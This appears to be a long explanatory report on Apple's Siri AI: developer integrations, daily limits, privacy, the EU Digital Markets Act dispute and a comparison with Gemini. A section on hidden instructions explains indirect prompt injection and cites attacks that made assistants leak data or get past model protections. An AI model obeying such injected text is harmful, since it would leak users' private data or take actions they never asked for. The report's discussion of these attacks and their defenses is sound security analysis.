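So far, there is little evidence of how well this works for ordinary users. AI Strides' *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to Developers* (2026) called the integrations' real-world reliability unverified and said the decisive test would come once customers could use them. Developers' own results would be useful evidence by then, but developers choose which scenarios to test and have little reason to publish bad scores.

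### Who can use it, and when

Developers can now try custom tools and skills in their own test builds and share them with internal testers through TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing unfinished apps. Internal testers belong to the developer's own team, so a company can't yet try the feature on a large group of customers. iClarified reported that Apple will accept App Store submissions of apps that use these features in the spring of 2027.

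Viticci's statement that "any app can work with Siri AI now" is therefore true only for developers. An iPhone owner who installs iOS 27.3 on the day of its release will get the new actions in Apple's own apps but won't be able to order from a shopping app through a custom tool. Voorhees expected iOS 27.3 in January, based on earlier years, while other reports gave December. Either way, users will have to wait months for the first third-party tools. The only improvement for third-party apps in iOS 27.3 itself is that developers will be able to design how information from their apps looks inside Siri.

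When the tools arrive, they should work on every iPhone that supports Siri AI. Apple's engineers said there were no extra restrictions on older models such as the iPhone 15 Pro.

### Daily limits and paid access

Apple is introducing daily limits while making longer requests possible. In September, Apple warned on a support page that it would limit some features that rely on its servers, including Siri AI, and would offer more access "for a fee". It revised the page in November, and Hackett (2026) reproduced the new text in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*. The fee is a subscription to one of the larger iCloud+ storage plans, starting with the 27.3 release.

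Apple calls the free limit "generous" but has not published a number. In early December, *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) reported that the free limit would fall from 320 requests a day to 20 on each device. The last column below shows what each plan would allow if 20 is correct.

| Plan | Apple's stated limit | Requests a day, if the free limit is 20 |
|---|---|---|
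| Free | Standard | 20 |
| iCloud+ with 50 GB | Standard | 20 |
| iCloud+ with 200 GB | Up to 2 times | Up to 40 |
| iCloud+ with 2 TB | Up to 5 times | Up to 100 |
| iCloud+ with 6 TB | Up to 10 times | Up to 200 |
| iCloud+ with 12 TB | Up to 20 times | Up to 400 |

The cheapest paid plan adds nothing. If the reported figures are right, only subscribers to the largest plan would have a higher limit than free users have had until now. The figures come from a leak about test software, so Apple may still change them. Apple's usage terms also let it change the limits at any time.

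The limits apply only to what Apple calls advanced requests. Viticci, in *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*, quotes Apple's examples. "Text Mark that Annika's party is at 123 Main Street" is an everyday request, which still works after the user reaches the limit. Asking Siri to text Mark the address of the party and tell him when to leave is advanced, because Siri first has to find the address and work out the travel time. Siri tells users when they reach the limit, and advanced requests then pause until the limit resets or they move to a larger plan.

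Users are therefore most likely to run out of requests that chain actions across apps. It is less clear how Apple will count a short custom action, such as logging a visit to a contact, which needs only one step but runs on Apple's servers like every custom tool. If Apple counts it as advanced, an app outside the predefined categories could stop responding to Siri late in the day, while Apple's Calendar app would still accept new events.

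Apple hasn't said whether a request with 30 tool calls uses more of the allowance than a request with two. It does say that complexity and demand on its systems can affect the limits, so a long request may well use more. Users who hit the limit partway through a chain of tool calls could be left with a half-finished task, though Apple may let a request finish once it has started.

The limits would also slow independent tests. A comparison that needs 400 advanced requests would take 20 days on one iPhone on the free tier, at 20 requests a day. Apple's terms allow it to restrict "automated" use, which might affect researchers who use software to make the requests.

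AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) reported that Apple, without giving a reason, was preventing users in some countries from paying for higher limits. Viticci wasn't surprised that Apple had limited use of its server models, as other AI companies have, but he found it a little funny to ration models that he rates so poorly.

### Developers' enthusiasm

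Many developers were delighted. Tsai collected their first reactions. Steve Troughton-Smith wrote that Apple had built almost exactly what he was looking for. He pointed out that other AI agents, such as Claude and Codex, could clearly read the same skills, so a developer who writes good instructions for Siri may be able to use them with those agents too. Greg Pierce hadn't expected Apple to connect custom actions to Siri AI until its next developer conference, in the summer of 2027. Morgan, who learned of the change from a post on X, was also pleased.

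Anders Borum was extremely happy with the design but asked for a way to offer an action to Siri AI without also showing it in Shortcuts. An action that works well in Shortcuts, where the user fills in each detail by hand, isn't always the best tool for a model.

These developers were reacting to documentation and early test software, and mainly to the removal of a restriction that had annoyed them since June. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that they will build tools for Siri AI, but much weaker evidence that Siri will use those tools correctly, which none of them had yet been able to test with customers.

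Rui Carmo, who has no access to Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union, called the announcement "vaguely insulting and highly disingenuous".

### Worries about fees and customers

In May 2026, a month before Apple announced Siri AI, press reports said developers were worried about fees. So far, Apple has announced paid access only for users, and neither its usage terms nor its support page on limits includes a charge for developers when Siri AI operates their apps. But Apple wrote both documents for users, so they are weak evidence of whether it will charge developers when App Store submissions open in the spring. Apple already takes a commission on most digital goods sold inside apps, and neither document exempts purchases that begin with Siri.

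Usage limits may also affect developers indirectly. In the November question session, someone asked whether the limits would apply to the developer or the user, and Gubarenko reports that the engineers had no definite answer. Apple's support page, published 11 days later, sets a limit for each device, so a customer's requests should count against the customer's own allowance. The developer would then pay nothing extra, but the app's Siri AI features might stop working partway through the day for customers on the free plan. Apple's limits also cover third-party apps that use its server models for their own AI features.

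The other worry, which Eric Seufert raised in September, is that apps could lose direct contact with their users. The preview makes this more concrete because a tool can run in an extension, so a customer could order groceries without opening the shop's app. The shop would still get the sale, but it would lose the chance to show a special offer, suggest another product or ask the customer to join a loyalty scheme. A free app funded by advertising might earn nothing when used this way.

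Apple takes the opposite view and presents the preview as a new way for businesses "to reach and serve their customers". This claim is plausible for a small app that people forget they have installed. If Siri finds one of the app's entities in a search, the app gets used when it otherwise would not have been. The claim is less persuasive for a company like Amazon, whose customers already open its app often.

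Developers keep some control, because Apple makes them choose each tool that Siri AI can use. A shop could let Siri AI search its products but not place orders, much as Amazon's app did in September, so customers would still have to open the app to buy. That shop risks losing sales to a competitor that lets Siri AI complete the order.

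## Permission, privacy and protection against hostile instructions

Developers choose which actions to offer Siri AI, but Siri AI also needs the user's email, messages or contacts for many requests. Other people might then see this private data. Siri AI might also do something harmful with data it was right to read, such as sending it to the wrong person. Encryption helps keep the data private, but it doesn't stop Siri AI from sending a message it shouldn't.

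### Where the data goes

Suppose a user says "send Anna the address of my hotel on Telegram". The address is in a booking email in Apple's Mail app, and Telegram is a third-party app. Like Apple's example of texting Mark the address of a party, this request would probably need a server model. The table is based on that assumption and uses "probably" to mark further inferences.

| Step | Stays on the phone | Goes to Private Cloud Compute | Telegram receives | The user may have to approve |
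|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | The choice of model | The request | Nothing | Nothing |
| Find the hotel | The index and the search | Probably the address, perhaps more of the email | Nothing | Access to data Siri AI hasn't used before |
| Choose the action | The App Toolbox | Probably descriptions of likely actions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Send the message | Telegram's code for sending | Probably a report that it worked | The recipient and the text | Sending the message, unlocking the phone |

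Apple says that the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox "work entirely on device", but its engineers said in November that requests with custom tools go through Private Cloud Compute. Both statements can be true because the phone keeps the index and the list of app actions, runs the searches and carries out the actions, while the model that chooses the searches and actions can run on a server.

In Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session at the June conference, engineers said that if the server needs more context, the phone looks it up and sends it, and that this can happen several times in one request. The phone doesn't send the whole mailbox, but it probably sends the hotel's address. "Entirely on device" is therefore easy to misread as a promise that nothing in the index ever leaves the phone.

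The engineers also said that Siri AI gives a third-party app only the data needed for the request. Telegram's maker would learn about as much as if the user had typed the message, and wouldn't see the booking email. An app that runs its own searches learns a little more, because Siri passes it the user's search words.

The iPhone's usual permissions, such as location access, still apply when Siri AI handles a request. Siri AI may also ask for access to a particular app, as it did in the July car tests that Lovejoy described.

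Apple promises that it can't see personal data sent to Private Cloud Compute, but a phone may also send data elsewhere. A July version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, from before the release of Siri AI, lists other details a phone may send to Apple, such as contacts' names and their relationship to the user. Apple may also keep some Siri data for up to two years to improve its products. It is unclear how much of this applies to Siri AI.

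### What Private Cloud Compute guarantees

With an ordinary cloud service, users have to trust the company not to read or keep their data. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, so that outsiders could check that it does neither. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements, which the table explains in plainer terms.

| Apple's term | What it means |
|---|---|
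| Stateless computation | A server uses personal data only for the request and keeps none of it afterward |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits back up the promises, so they don't depend on company policy alone |
| No privileged runtime access | Nobody, including Apple's staff, has a special way into a running server |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single out one person's requests |
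| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it |

The phone enforces part of this itself. Each server has to send it an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. If someone installed altered software, the attestation would change and the phone would refuse to use that server. The servers also erase their storage every time they restart.

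Apple publishes the server software and the source code for part of it. Anyone can download a "virtual research environment" that runs the same software on an ordinary Mac, and Apple offers rewards for security flaws that people find this way. A researcher could discover that the software was secretly keeping a log of requests. Privacy checks don't show whether the model will pick the right person when a user knows more than one Anna.

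Florian Schaub, who studies usable privacy at the University of Michigan, points out in Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* that few iPhone owners could carry out such an inspection. He still welcomes Apple's openness, because researchers and regulators can examine the system on users' behalf.

### The move into Google's data centers

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. Apple then extended it to Google Cloud, where Apple runs Cloud Pro, its most capable model. Requests that chain several app actions are therefore among the most likely to run on Google's servers. Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's, according to InfoQ (2026).

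In Google's data centers, Apple depends on Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip called Titan. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Titan helps ensure that each machine starts up with the right software. The Intel and NVIDIA chips isolate data and protect it even while processing it, a technique called confidential computing.

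Apple decided this wasn't enough by itself. For any component that could leak user data, it requires proof from at least two independent vendors that the software is genuine, so an attacker who compromised only one vendor's part should still fail. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered one. Phones accept only software that Apple has approved. If this works as Apple describes, Google supplies and houses the machines but can't read the requests.

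The protections weren't all in place at the start. Apple wrote in June that the Google version was "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, but didn't list what was missing. Scientific American said that month that people largely had to take Apple's word for the arrangement's security until outsiders could inspect it. Apple promised outsiders published software, research tools and access to live servers, as well as an updated security guide later in 2026. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say that the software running the host machines is open source.

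Users have little say in where Siri AI processes a request. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, nothing on the screen shows whether a request stayed on the phone. Apple confirmed in the developer forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management* that organizations can't restrict Apple Intelligence to on-device features, but they can turn off individual features that may use servers.

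### When Siri AI has to ask

Siri AI asks for confirmation before some actions, and Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a developer session from the June conference, explains how the system decides which. Apple gives each schema a risk rating based on what the action could do. It rates deleting photos as high-risk, and also treats sending data off the phone or changing shared content as risky. Before an action runs, the system combines this rating with the current situation and asks the user if the overall risk is high. If the user declines, the app's code doesn't run.

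Even an action that looks harmless can carry some risk, depending on the situation. Setting a timer can't do much damage, but Siri AI may later reread the timer's label. If the label came from a hostile email, it could mislead the model in a new conversation. The system can therefore ask before setting a timer in some situations and set it without asking in others.

Apple's ratings are internal, so the user in the Telegram example can't be sure in advance that Siri AI will ask before sending. It is also unclear how the system rates custom tools, which perform actions that have no schema, such as ordering groceries or canceling a booking.

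Siri also works on the lock screen, so a stranger holding the phone can talk to it. Each schema therefore has a default rule on whether the user must unlock the phone first. Developers can make the rule stricter but not weaker. If they try to weaken it, Apple's programming tool reports an error. For an action without a schema, developers set the rule themselves, so a careless developer could let anyone who picks up the phone run a risky action without unlocking it.

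### Keeping an app away from Siri AI

A developer can keep an app's content out of the index and offer no actions. In September, Siri AI could still analyze what was on the screen, and it doesn't need a developer's tags just to read visible text. According to anoni.net, neither users nor developers could block this onscreen awareness at that point.

Signal, a messaging app known for its strong encryption, has since tried to close this gap. In November, Klosowski (2026) reported in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that Signal had updated its iPhone and Android apps to limit AI agents' access to private chats. The protection is on by default. Klosowski writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had campaigned for such limits.

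Users can also block Siri AI from specific apps by selecting them under Settings > Siri > Excluded Apps > Add Apps (Kasiya, 2026, *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*). If a user excludes Messages, Siri AI can no longer read messages or reply to them. Onscreen awareness also stops working in excluded apps, and they may disappear from search and suggestions. Users apparently can't use this setting to let Siri AI send messages without also letting it read old ones.

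The evidence points clearly to the Excluded Apps setting arriving in iOS 27.2, although some accounts place it in the summer betas. Apple released iOS 27.2 on October 26, according to MacRumors' *Everything New in iOS 27 Beta 2*. Apple's release notes from that day list the setting as an addition, and Klosowski (2026) also described it as new two days later in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. Even people testing iOS 27.2 couldn't have had it before September 16, when Christoffel (2026) reported the first beta in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*.

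An older setting may explain the confusion. In August, a developer in the forum thread *Is there any way to re-enable App Shortcuts Siri opt-in on watchOS* mentioned a switch for each app that could turn its spoken shortcuts back on. When iOS 27 came out, users who wanted to limit Siri AI had to find several such switches, none of which blocked onscreen awareness. Klosowski's *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (2026) was a guide to finding them.

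iOS 27.2 introduced the setting for excluding an app, but it also expanded what Siri AI can read to include voicemails, photos attached to messages, Safari history and its own past conversations with the user. Excluding an app protects only the user's own phone. If five people share a group chat and one excludes the app, Siri AI may still read the conversation on the other four phones.

EFF's main concern is encrypted messaging. Someone who sends a message through Signal expects only the recipient to read it, but an assistant on the recipient's phone might send the text to a server without either of them noticing. Even if Private Cloud Compute works as promised, the message would still have gone somewhere they didn't expect. According to anoni.net, EFF also wants Apple to let people use only on-device AI features, as Samsung has done with Galaxy AI.

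### Instructions hidden in content

A language model receives the user's request and the email it is processing as one stream of text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's words from a stranger's. If a web page or shared document contains text that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous combination of abilities in an assistant: reading private data, taking in content from untrusted sources and sending information out. Siri AI does all three. Apple's engineers use the same idea but widen the third ability to any action with side effects, since an attacker could also delete photos or spend the user's money.

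The Siri that Apple postponed in 2025 would have had the same combination. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Willison had a hunch, but no direct evidence, that security was partly responsible for the delay.

An attack can change the details of an action the user requested, for example by sending the attacker a message meant for the user's mother. It can also make the assistant do something else entirely, such as sending an email's contents to a stranger when the user only wanted a summary. Private Cloud Compute does not prevent either attack, because its servers could process the request privately and the phone would still send the data to the attacker. Apple cites the danger of hijacked assistants when it argues against European rules on access for rival AI systems.

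Excluding an app helps against both spying and manipulation. If Siri AI can't read a user's Telegram chats, it can't leak them, and a hostile message there can't influence it, but it also can't help with those chats.

### Apple's defenses, and the evidence for them

Apple's engineers say prompt injection remains an unsolved research problem, so they try to limit the damage. They recommend starting with protections that work outside the model, such as confirmations and the rules for a locked phone. If hostile text leads the model to choose a dangerous action, the user can still refuse to confirm it.

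Siri AI also uses spotlighting, which marks text from untrusted sources so that the model is less likely to treat it as an instruction. Attacks are still possible, because an attacker can write text designed to overcome the marking. Apple suggests that developers who build their own AI features remove sensitive details from the model's input. Apple doesn't specify whether Siri AI does this too.

Confirmations can also help users catch ordinary mistakes, but only if they show the right details. A prompt with the recipient's full name and the message text might reveal that Siri AI had picked the wrong Anna, but "Send this message?" would not. People tend to stop reading prompts that appear too often. If a chain of ten actions needed six approvals, many users would probably tap through the last few without reading them.

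The rule that limits custom tools to apps in the current context probably also helps. A hostile email shouldn't be able to trigger an order through a coffee app that the user hasn't named or opened. It might still trigger a more widely available action, such as sending a message, so confirmations remain important for those actions.

There is very little public evidence of how well these defenses work in Siri AI. Scientific American noted in June that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use, and no detailed results seem to have appeared since its release. The best-known case involves a different assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

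The closest finding on Apple's software comes from tests of the on-device model in iOS 26, which preceded Siri AI. Researchers at the security organization RSAC got their attack past its protections in 76 percent of 100 random tests, 9to5Mac reported in 2026. They had told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4. AppleInsider pointed out that building a model into the operating system can let one successful attack affect several apps. The 76 percent figure can't be applied to Siri AI, which uses newer models and asks for confirmation before risky actions. But Siri AI can do far more in apps than the older model could, so a successful attack could cause more harm.

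## Why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the European Union

Apple introduced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, and announced the same day that iPhones and iPads in the European Union would not get it. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that sets obligations for very large technology platforms it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, replied the next day that the decision was Apple's alone. By early December the two sides had announced neither an agreement nor a launch date.

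### What Apple withholds

EU iPhone owners can install iOS 27, but they don't get Siri AI's actions in apps, the Siri app, the new writing tools or the Siri mode in the Camera app, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026).

In its main announcement of Siri AI, Apple wrote that Apple Watch users in the EU would have access. It contradicted this in the DMA statement, published the same day, where it wrote that they wouldn't, because the Watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Apple's later statements also exclude the Watch. These include the footnotes to its September announcements, as shown in MacStories' *All the ‘Surprise and Shine’ Release Dates and Features, Visualized* (2026), and a statement of October 26, quoted in Tsai's *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026).

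| Device | Operating system | Designated under the DMA | Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iOS | Yes | No |
| iPad | iPadOS | Yes | No |
| Apple Watch | watchOS | No | No, because it depends on the iPhone |
| Mac | macOS | No | Yes |
| Vision Pro | visionOS | No | Yes |

The third column explains most of the fourth. The DMA's obligations apply only to services that the Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and customers. For Apple, these are iOS, iPadOS, the App Store and the Safari browser. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, says Siri AI could launch on the Mac and Vision Pro because their operating systems are not designated.

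Privacy law alone can't explain why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the EU. The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, covers Macs as well as iPhones, and Apple still released an assistant for Macs in the EU that searches people's messages and email.

Many Mac users in the EU still can't use Siri AI in their own language. *Siri AI* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the October update added French, Portuguese and Spanish, but still not German. Apple promised to add traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year, but none of these is an official EU language.

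### What this means for European developers

Apple also said in June that developers in the EU could not test or use Siri AI features for their apps on the iPhone, iPad or Watch. Suppose a company in Berlin sells a hiking app, mostly to Americans. It can presumably write the app's actions, run them in Shortcuts and check that its trails appear in Spotlight. But it can't do the last test that Apple recommends, which is to ask Siri AI for a trail on an iPhone.

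If the company also makes a Mac version, it could test there, because the November preview that opened Siri AI to any app includes macOS. The results might not carry over to the iPhone, where the app's screens are probably different. Tsai quotes Rui Carmo, who objected that the preview was announced for "any developer" but left out the iPhone for developers like him.

The disadvantage will grow in spring 2027, when Apple starts accepting apps with custom Siri AI actions in the App Store. By then, American developers will have had months to find out which descriptions cause Siri AI to make mistakes. A European developer whose customers are all in the EU has little reason to do this work yet, so if Siri AI does arrive there, it may at first work with few local apps.

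### The duty to share features with rivals

The rule at issue, Article 6(7) of the DMA, requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to give other companies free and effective access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. If Siri AI can send a message through another company's app on an iPhone, a rival assistant should be able to do so too. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that this access is "subject to user consent". Apple has this duty because it controls iOS, even though Siri itself is not a designated service.

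The article makes an exception for "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures that a gatekeeper takes to stop this access from compromising the integrity of its operating system or virtual assistant, but the gatekeeper has to justify them. Much of the dispute is about how far this exception goes.

The European Commission can enforce the duty in two ways. Under Article 8(2), it can issue a specification decision, which sets out what the company must do. The Commission has six months to complete this process, which can't end in a fine. It can also investigate whether a company has broken the law and, if it has, fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20 percent for repeated infringements. For Apple, 10 percent would be tens of billions of dollars.

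Apple has already received two specification decisions. One covers nine iOS features used mainly by connected devices, such as other companies' watches and headphones, and the other covers how Apple handles requests for access. Neither is about assistants, and the Commission doesn't seem to have opened a formal case over Siri AI. As long as Apple keeps Siri AI off EU iPhones, the assistant has no access there for rivals to match.

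The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes how Google must open 11 Android features to assistants that compete with Gemini. The Commission opened the case on January 27, 2026 and adopted its decision on July 16, five weeks after Apple's announcement. The decision doesn't bind Apple, but it is the best available guide to what the Commission thinks Article 6(7) requires for an assistant.

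### Apple's case

Apple says that under the regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the law, it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' private data and direct control of other installed apps from the day Siri AI launched in the EU. A rival assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user's ongoing oversight and control. Apple adds that attackers can hijack AI systems, a risk that also applies to Siri AI.

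Apple says it proposed Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that would let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. Apple would have launched Siri AI in the EU while introducing the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), the plan would have protected privacy by limiting the data that assistants could access. The Commission rejected this and all of Apple's other proposals.

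Apple objected to the DMA long before it announced Siri AI. In a submission to the Commission's review of the law, Apple (2025) recommended repealing it. Failing that, Apple wanted an independent agency to enforce the law and that agency to consult the EU's data protection and cybersecurity authorities. Apple therefore has a reason to blame the law for the missing assistant. Its request to consult security experts is still reasonable, since the dispute is largely about security.

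Some commentators share part of Apple's view. Szczepanski (2026) argues in *Siri AI* that lawmakers designed the DMA before there were AI agents that could use people's personal data to act for them. Markeviciute (2026) writes that the delay has turned the DMA into a consumer issue, and asks what measurable benefits the law has brought to consumers and company founders.

### The Commission's reply

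Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on June 9 that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped Apple from introducing new products. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to Regnier, Apple had not looked for a compliant solution and had only asked for an 18-month exemption. During that time, Regnier said, no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit.

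Regnier also rejected the idea that the Commission was careless about privacy. According to a transcript in *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, he said Apple had been unable to develop a way to give access that met the EU's own essential privacy and security standards. In its written Q&A, the Commission says an exemption would be illegal and might have entrenched Apple in a new market before rivals could compete.

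Apple says it designed a solution, while the Commission says Apple offered nothing concrete that complied with the law. Both accounts could be broadly accurate. Under the plan Apple describes, Siri AI would launch first and rivals would get access over the following 18 months. For a rival still waiting in month 12, that delay would work like an exemption, however good the intermediary eventually was. But the Commission's statement that Apple "merely" asked for an exemption omits the intermediary. Apple's announcement describes that intermediary, Trusted System Agent, in a single sentence, so outsiders can't judge whether it would have given rivals equal access even after 18 months.

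### Rival assistants and app makers

News coverage of the dispute quotes Apple and the Commission much more than the makers of rival assistants, whose views on Siri AI in particular are hard to find. The potential benefit to them is clearer. A company with a better model than Apple's could compete for everyday tasks on the iPhone if it had Siri AI's connections to apps.

The Commission makes the same argument about Android. It says an assistant that users install themselves can't start by voice command, act in other apps or understand the user's context the way Gemini can. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe (2026)*, a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, calls the draft Android measures "a substantive and well-targeted intervention" that could open the market and encourage innovation.

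App makers have mixed interests. The Commission expects them to benefit because more assistants would bring them more customers. A small shop might welcome orders from ChatGPT as well as from Siri AI. But a company that worries about Siri AI coming between it and its customers would worry about other assistants too. Signal, which has limited AI agents' access to its chats, presumably wouldn't want more of them reading the screen.

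### Would equal access need broader powers?

Apple warns about assistants that can do almost anything on a phone. Siri AI can't, because in other companies' apps it can take only declared actions and may need the user's confirmation. The most important question in the dispute is therefore whether rivals could have the same arrangement.

The Android decision suggests that they could. It treats declared actions and control of the screen separately. The first feature, structured on-device integration, covers tasks that both the app and the user have chosen to make available, such as sending a message or creating a note. This closely resembles App Intents. The second, screen automation, lets an assistant operate an app in a separate virtual window by imitating a person's actions. Google has to share screen automation because Gemini already has it.

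The table applies the same logic to the iPhone. The last column is inferred from the Android decision because the Commission has not published a list for Apple.

| Ability | What Siri AI has | What rivals would probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a request | "Hey Siri" and the side button | Their own wake word and an equivalent shortcut |
| Acting in apps | Actions that developers declare | The same actions, if the app and user allow it |
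| Finding content | The Spotlight semantic index | Searches of the same content, with consent |
| Reading the screen | Onscreen awareness | The same view of the screen, with consent |
| Pressing buttons in other apps | Nothing comparable | Nothing, unless Apple gives this to its own assistant |

On this reading, Apple's phrase "nearly unlimited access" is an overstatement. Apple would have to give rivals the same access as Siri AI, but it could keep many of the same protections. The system could run its risk check when ChatGPT tried to delete photos, just as it does for Siri AI. The rule that some actions need an unlocked phone and a setting for excluding apps could both apply to any assistant. Apple already lets people in Japan open other voice assistants with the side button.

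Other protections are harder to share with rivals. When Siri AI needs a server to read a hotel booking, it uses Private Cloud Compute, but a rival might send the same text to its own servers and store it. The rival would have no more power over the phone than Siri AI, but the user's data would be less safe. Apple also can't ensure that another company's model treats text differently when Apple marks it as untrusted. Apple's concern is strongest for these protections, though consent and the GDPR would still limit what a rival could do with the data.

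The Android decision leaves little room for Apple to answer these risks with checks for rivals only, such as a confirmation before every message. Under that decision, Google's solutions must be as effective as those its own services use and must not add "additional user friction". But Google may restrict five sensitive features, including declared actions and screen automation, to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Google and independent organizations will certify those assistants. If Apple had the same right, it would not have to give access to "any" assistant, which is what it feared in June.

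That fear was more reasonable at the time than it looks now. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, traces how the Commission's position changed. In the earlier decision on connected devices, the Commission told Apple that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from access. It also held that lawmakers had considered security and data protection as justifications for limiting access but had accepted only integrity. The April draft of the Android measures did not contain the certification scheme, so Apple had only the Commission's stricter position to rely on when it made its announcement.

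The analysis offers two explanations for the change. The one it finds more likely is that the Commission thinks AI agents carry greater risks than headphones and watches. That would support part of Apple's argument. But the analysis criticizes certification because it gives Google power over its own competitors. Google can set vague requirements, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and can temporarily suspend an assistant it considers harmful. Rivals on the iPhone could reasonably fear the same treatment from Apple.

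Timing is harder for the Commission to explain. Google has until August 1, 2027, just over a year after the decision, to open most of the features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Gemini stays on European phones in the meantime. If Apple's 18 months had begun with the September release, they would have ended in March 2028. The European Commission (2026) points out that Google has had to comply fully with the law since March 2024, so legally the new deadlines are not an exemption. But the wait would feel much the same to someone who wants to use a rival assistant.

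Apple could therefore share declared actions, permissions and confirmations with rivals without giving them broader powers than Siri AI has. The harder questions are what happens to the data afterward, how much extra checking Apple may require, and whether Siri AI can launch before rivals have access.

### The talks since June

On June 30, Tim Cook of Apple and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, discussed the dispute in a video call. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a friendlier tone, but Siri AI remained blocked. On October 5, Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) reported that negotiations had stalled.

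Apple's language has softened. In June, Federighi accused regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively". On October 26, Apple wrote that it was "working constructively with the EU in an attempt to find a path forward". The Commission likewise says it will keep discussing a safe solution that allows competition. Neither statement gives a date or identifies anything the other side has conceded.

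The Android decision gives Apple and the Commission a possible model, with certified assistants, user consent and deadlines for each feature. Apple could build equal access before it launches Siri AI, or the Commission could open a specification case to settle what equal access means. A new case would take up to six months, and Apple would then need time to build whatever the decision required. Unless they reach an agreement first, a case opened in December 2026 could easily leave EU iPhone owners without Siri AI through most of 2027.

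## Google's Gemini on Android as a comparison

When the European Commission ordered Google to open Android features to rival assistants, the features included both declared actions and control of the screen. Google's assistant, Gemini, can use apps in both ways, and it can also reach some companies' online services without using the app on the phone. Siri AI depends on what developers declare. Comparing it with Gemini gives some idea of how much that dependence limits Siri AI and what problems it lets Apple avoid.

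### Connected apps, declared functions and the screen

A connected app links Gemini to a company's online service. For example, a user can get tickets to an event without leaving the chat (McNeal, 2026, *Gemini just got a big upgrade with new connected apps*). Outside companies with connected apps include Dropbox, Instacart and OpenTable (Li, 2026, *Google adding more Connected Apps to Gemini & Search*). In August, Google's help pages listed 41 connected apps, and PPC Land (2026) noted that most worked only in the United States and in English. By late October, Gemini and Google Search together had more than 50 (Rao, 2026, *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search*).

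AppFunctions, which run on the phone, are Google's closest counterpart to App Intents. In an example from InfoQ (2026), a user asks Gemini for pictures of a cat from Samsung's Gallery app. Gemini shows the photos in its own window and can use them in a follow-up request, such as sharing one.

Outside developers can write AppFunctions now, but to use them with Gemini they have to join a preview of Google's Connected Apps Platform. *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place* (Mistry and Lowe, 2026) announced the preview, which started with developers based in the United States. Until an app's connection to Gemini is published, only testers on the developer's list can use the connection, according to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*.

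In March 2026, Google launched a beta of screen automation, in which Gemini taps and types in an app as a person would. The beta began in the United States and South Korea with six apps: Lyft, Uber, Uber Eats, Grubhub, DoorDash and Starbucks. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google added Britain, India and Japan on November 10. None of the five countries is in the European Union.

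| Method | Apps | Phones | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected apps | More than 50 across Gemini and Search | Probably no special model, because the connection runs online | Mostly the United States |
| AppFunctions in Gemini | Apps in the developer preview | Android 16 or later | Preview for developers based in the United States |
| Screen automation | 114 on Google's list, though not all of them work yet | Pixel 10 and 11, Galaxy S26 and some other recent Samsung flagships | United States, South Korea, Britain, India and Japan, depending on the phone |

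The figure of 114 comes from a list that Siddiqui (2026) found on phones running Android 17 and described in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*. The list in a test version of Android had 20 more entries. Google mentions only "select apps" on its help pages. Gemini can operate an app only if it is on the list and its digital signature matches the official version from Google's Play Store. In India, Gemini can therefore order food through Zomato but not through its rival Swiggy. Gemini couldn't yet operate Microsoft Word or Outlook, although both were on the list.

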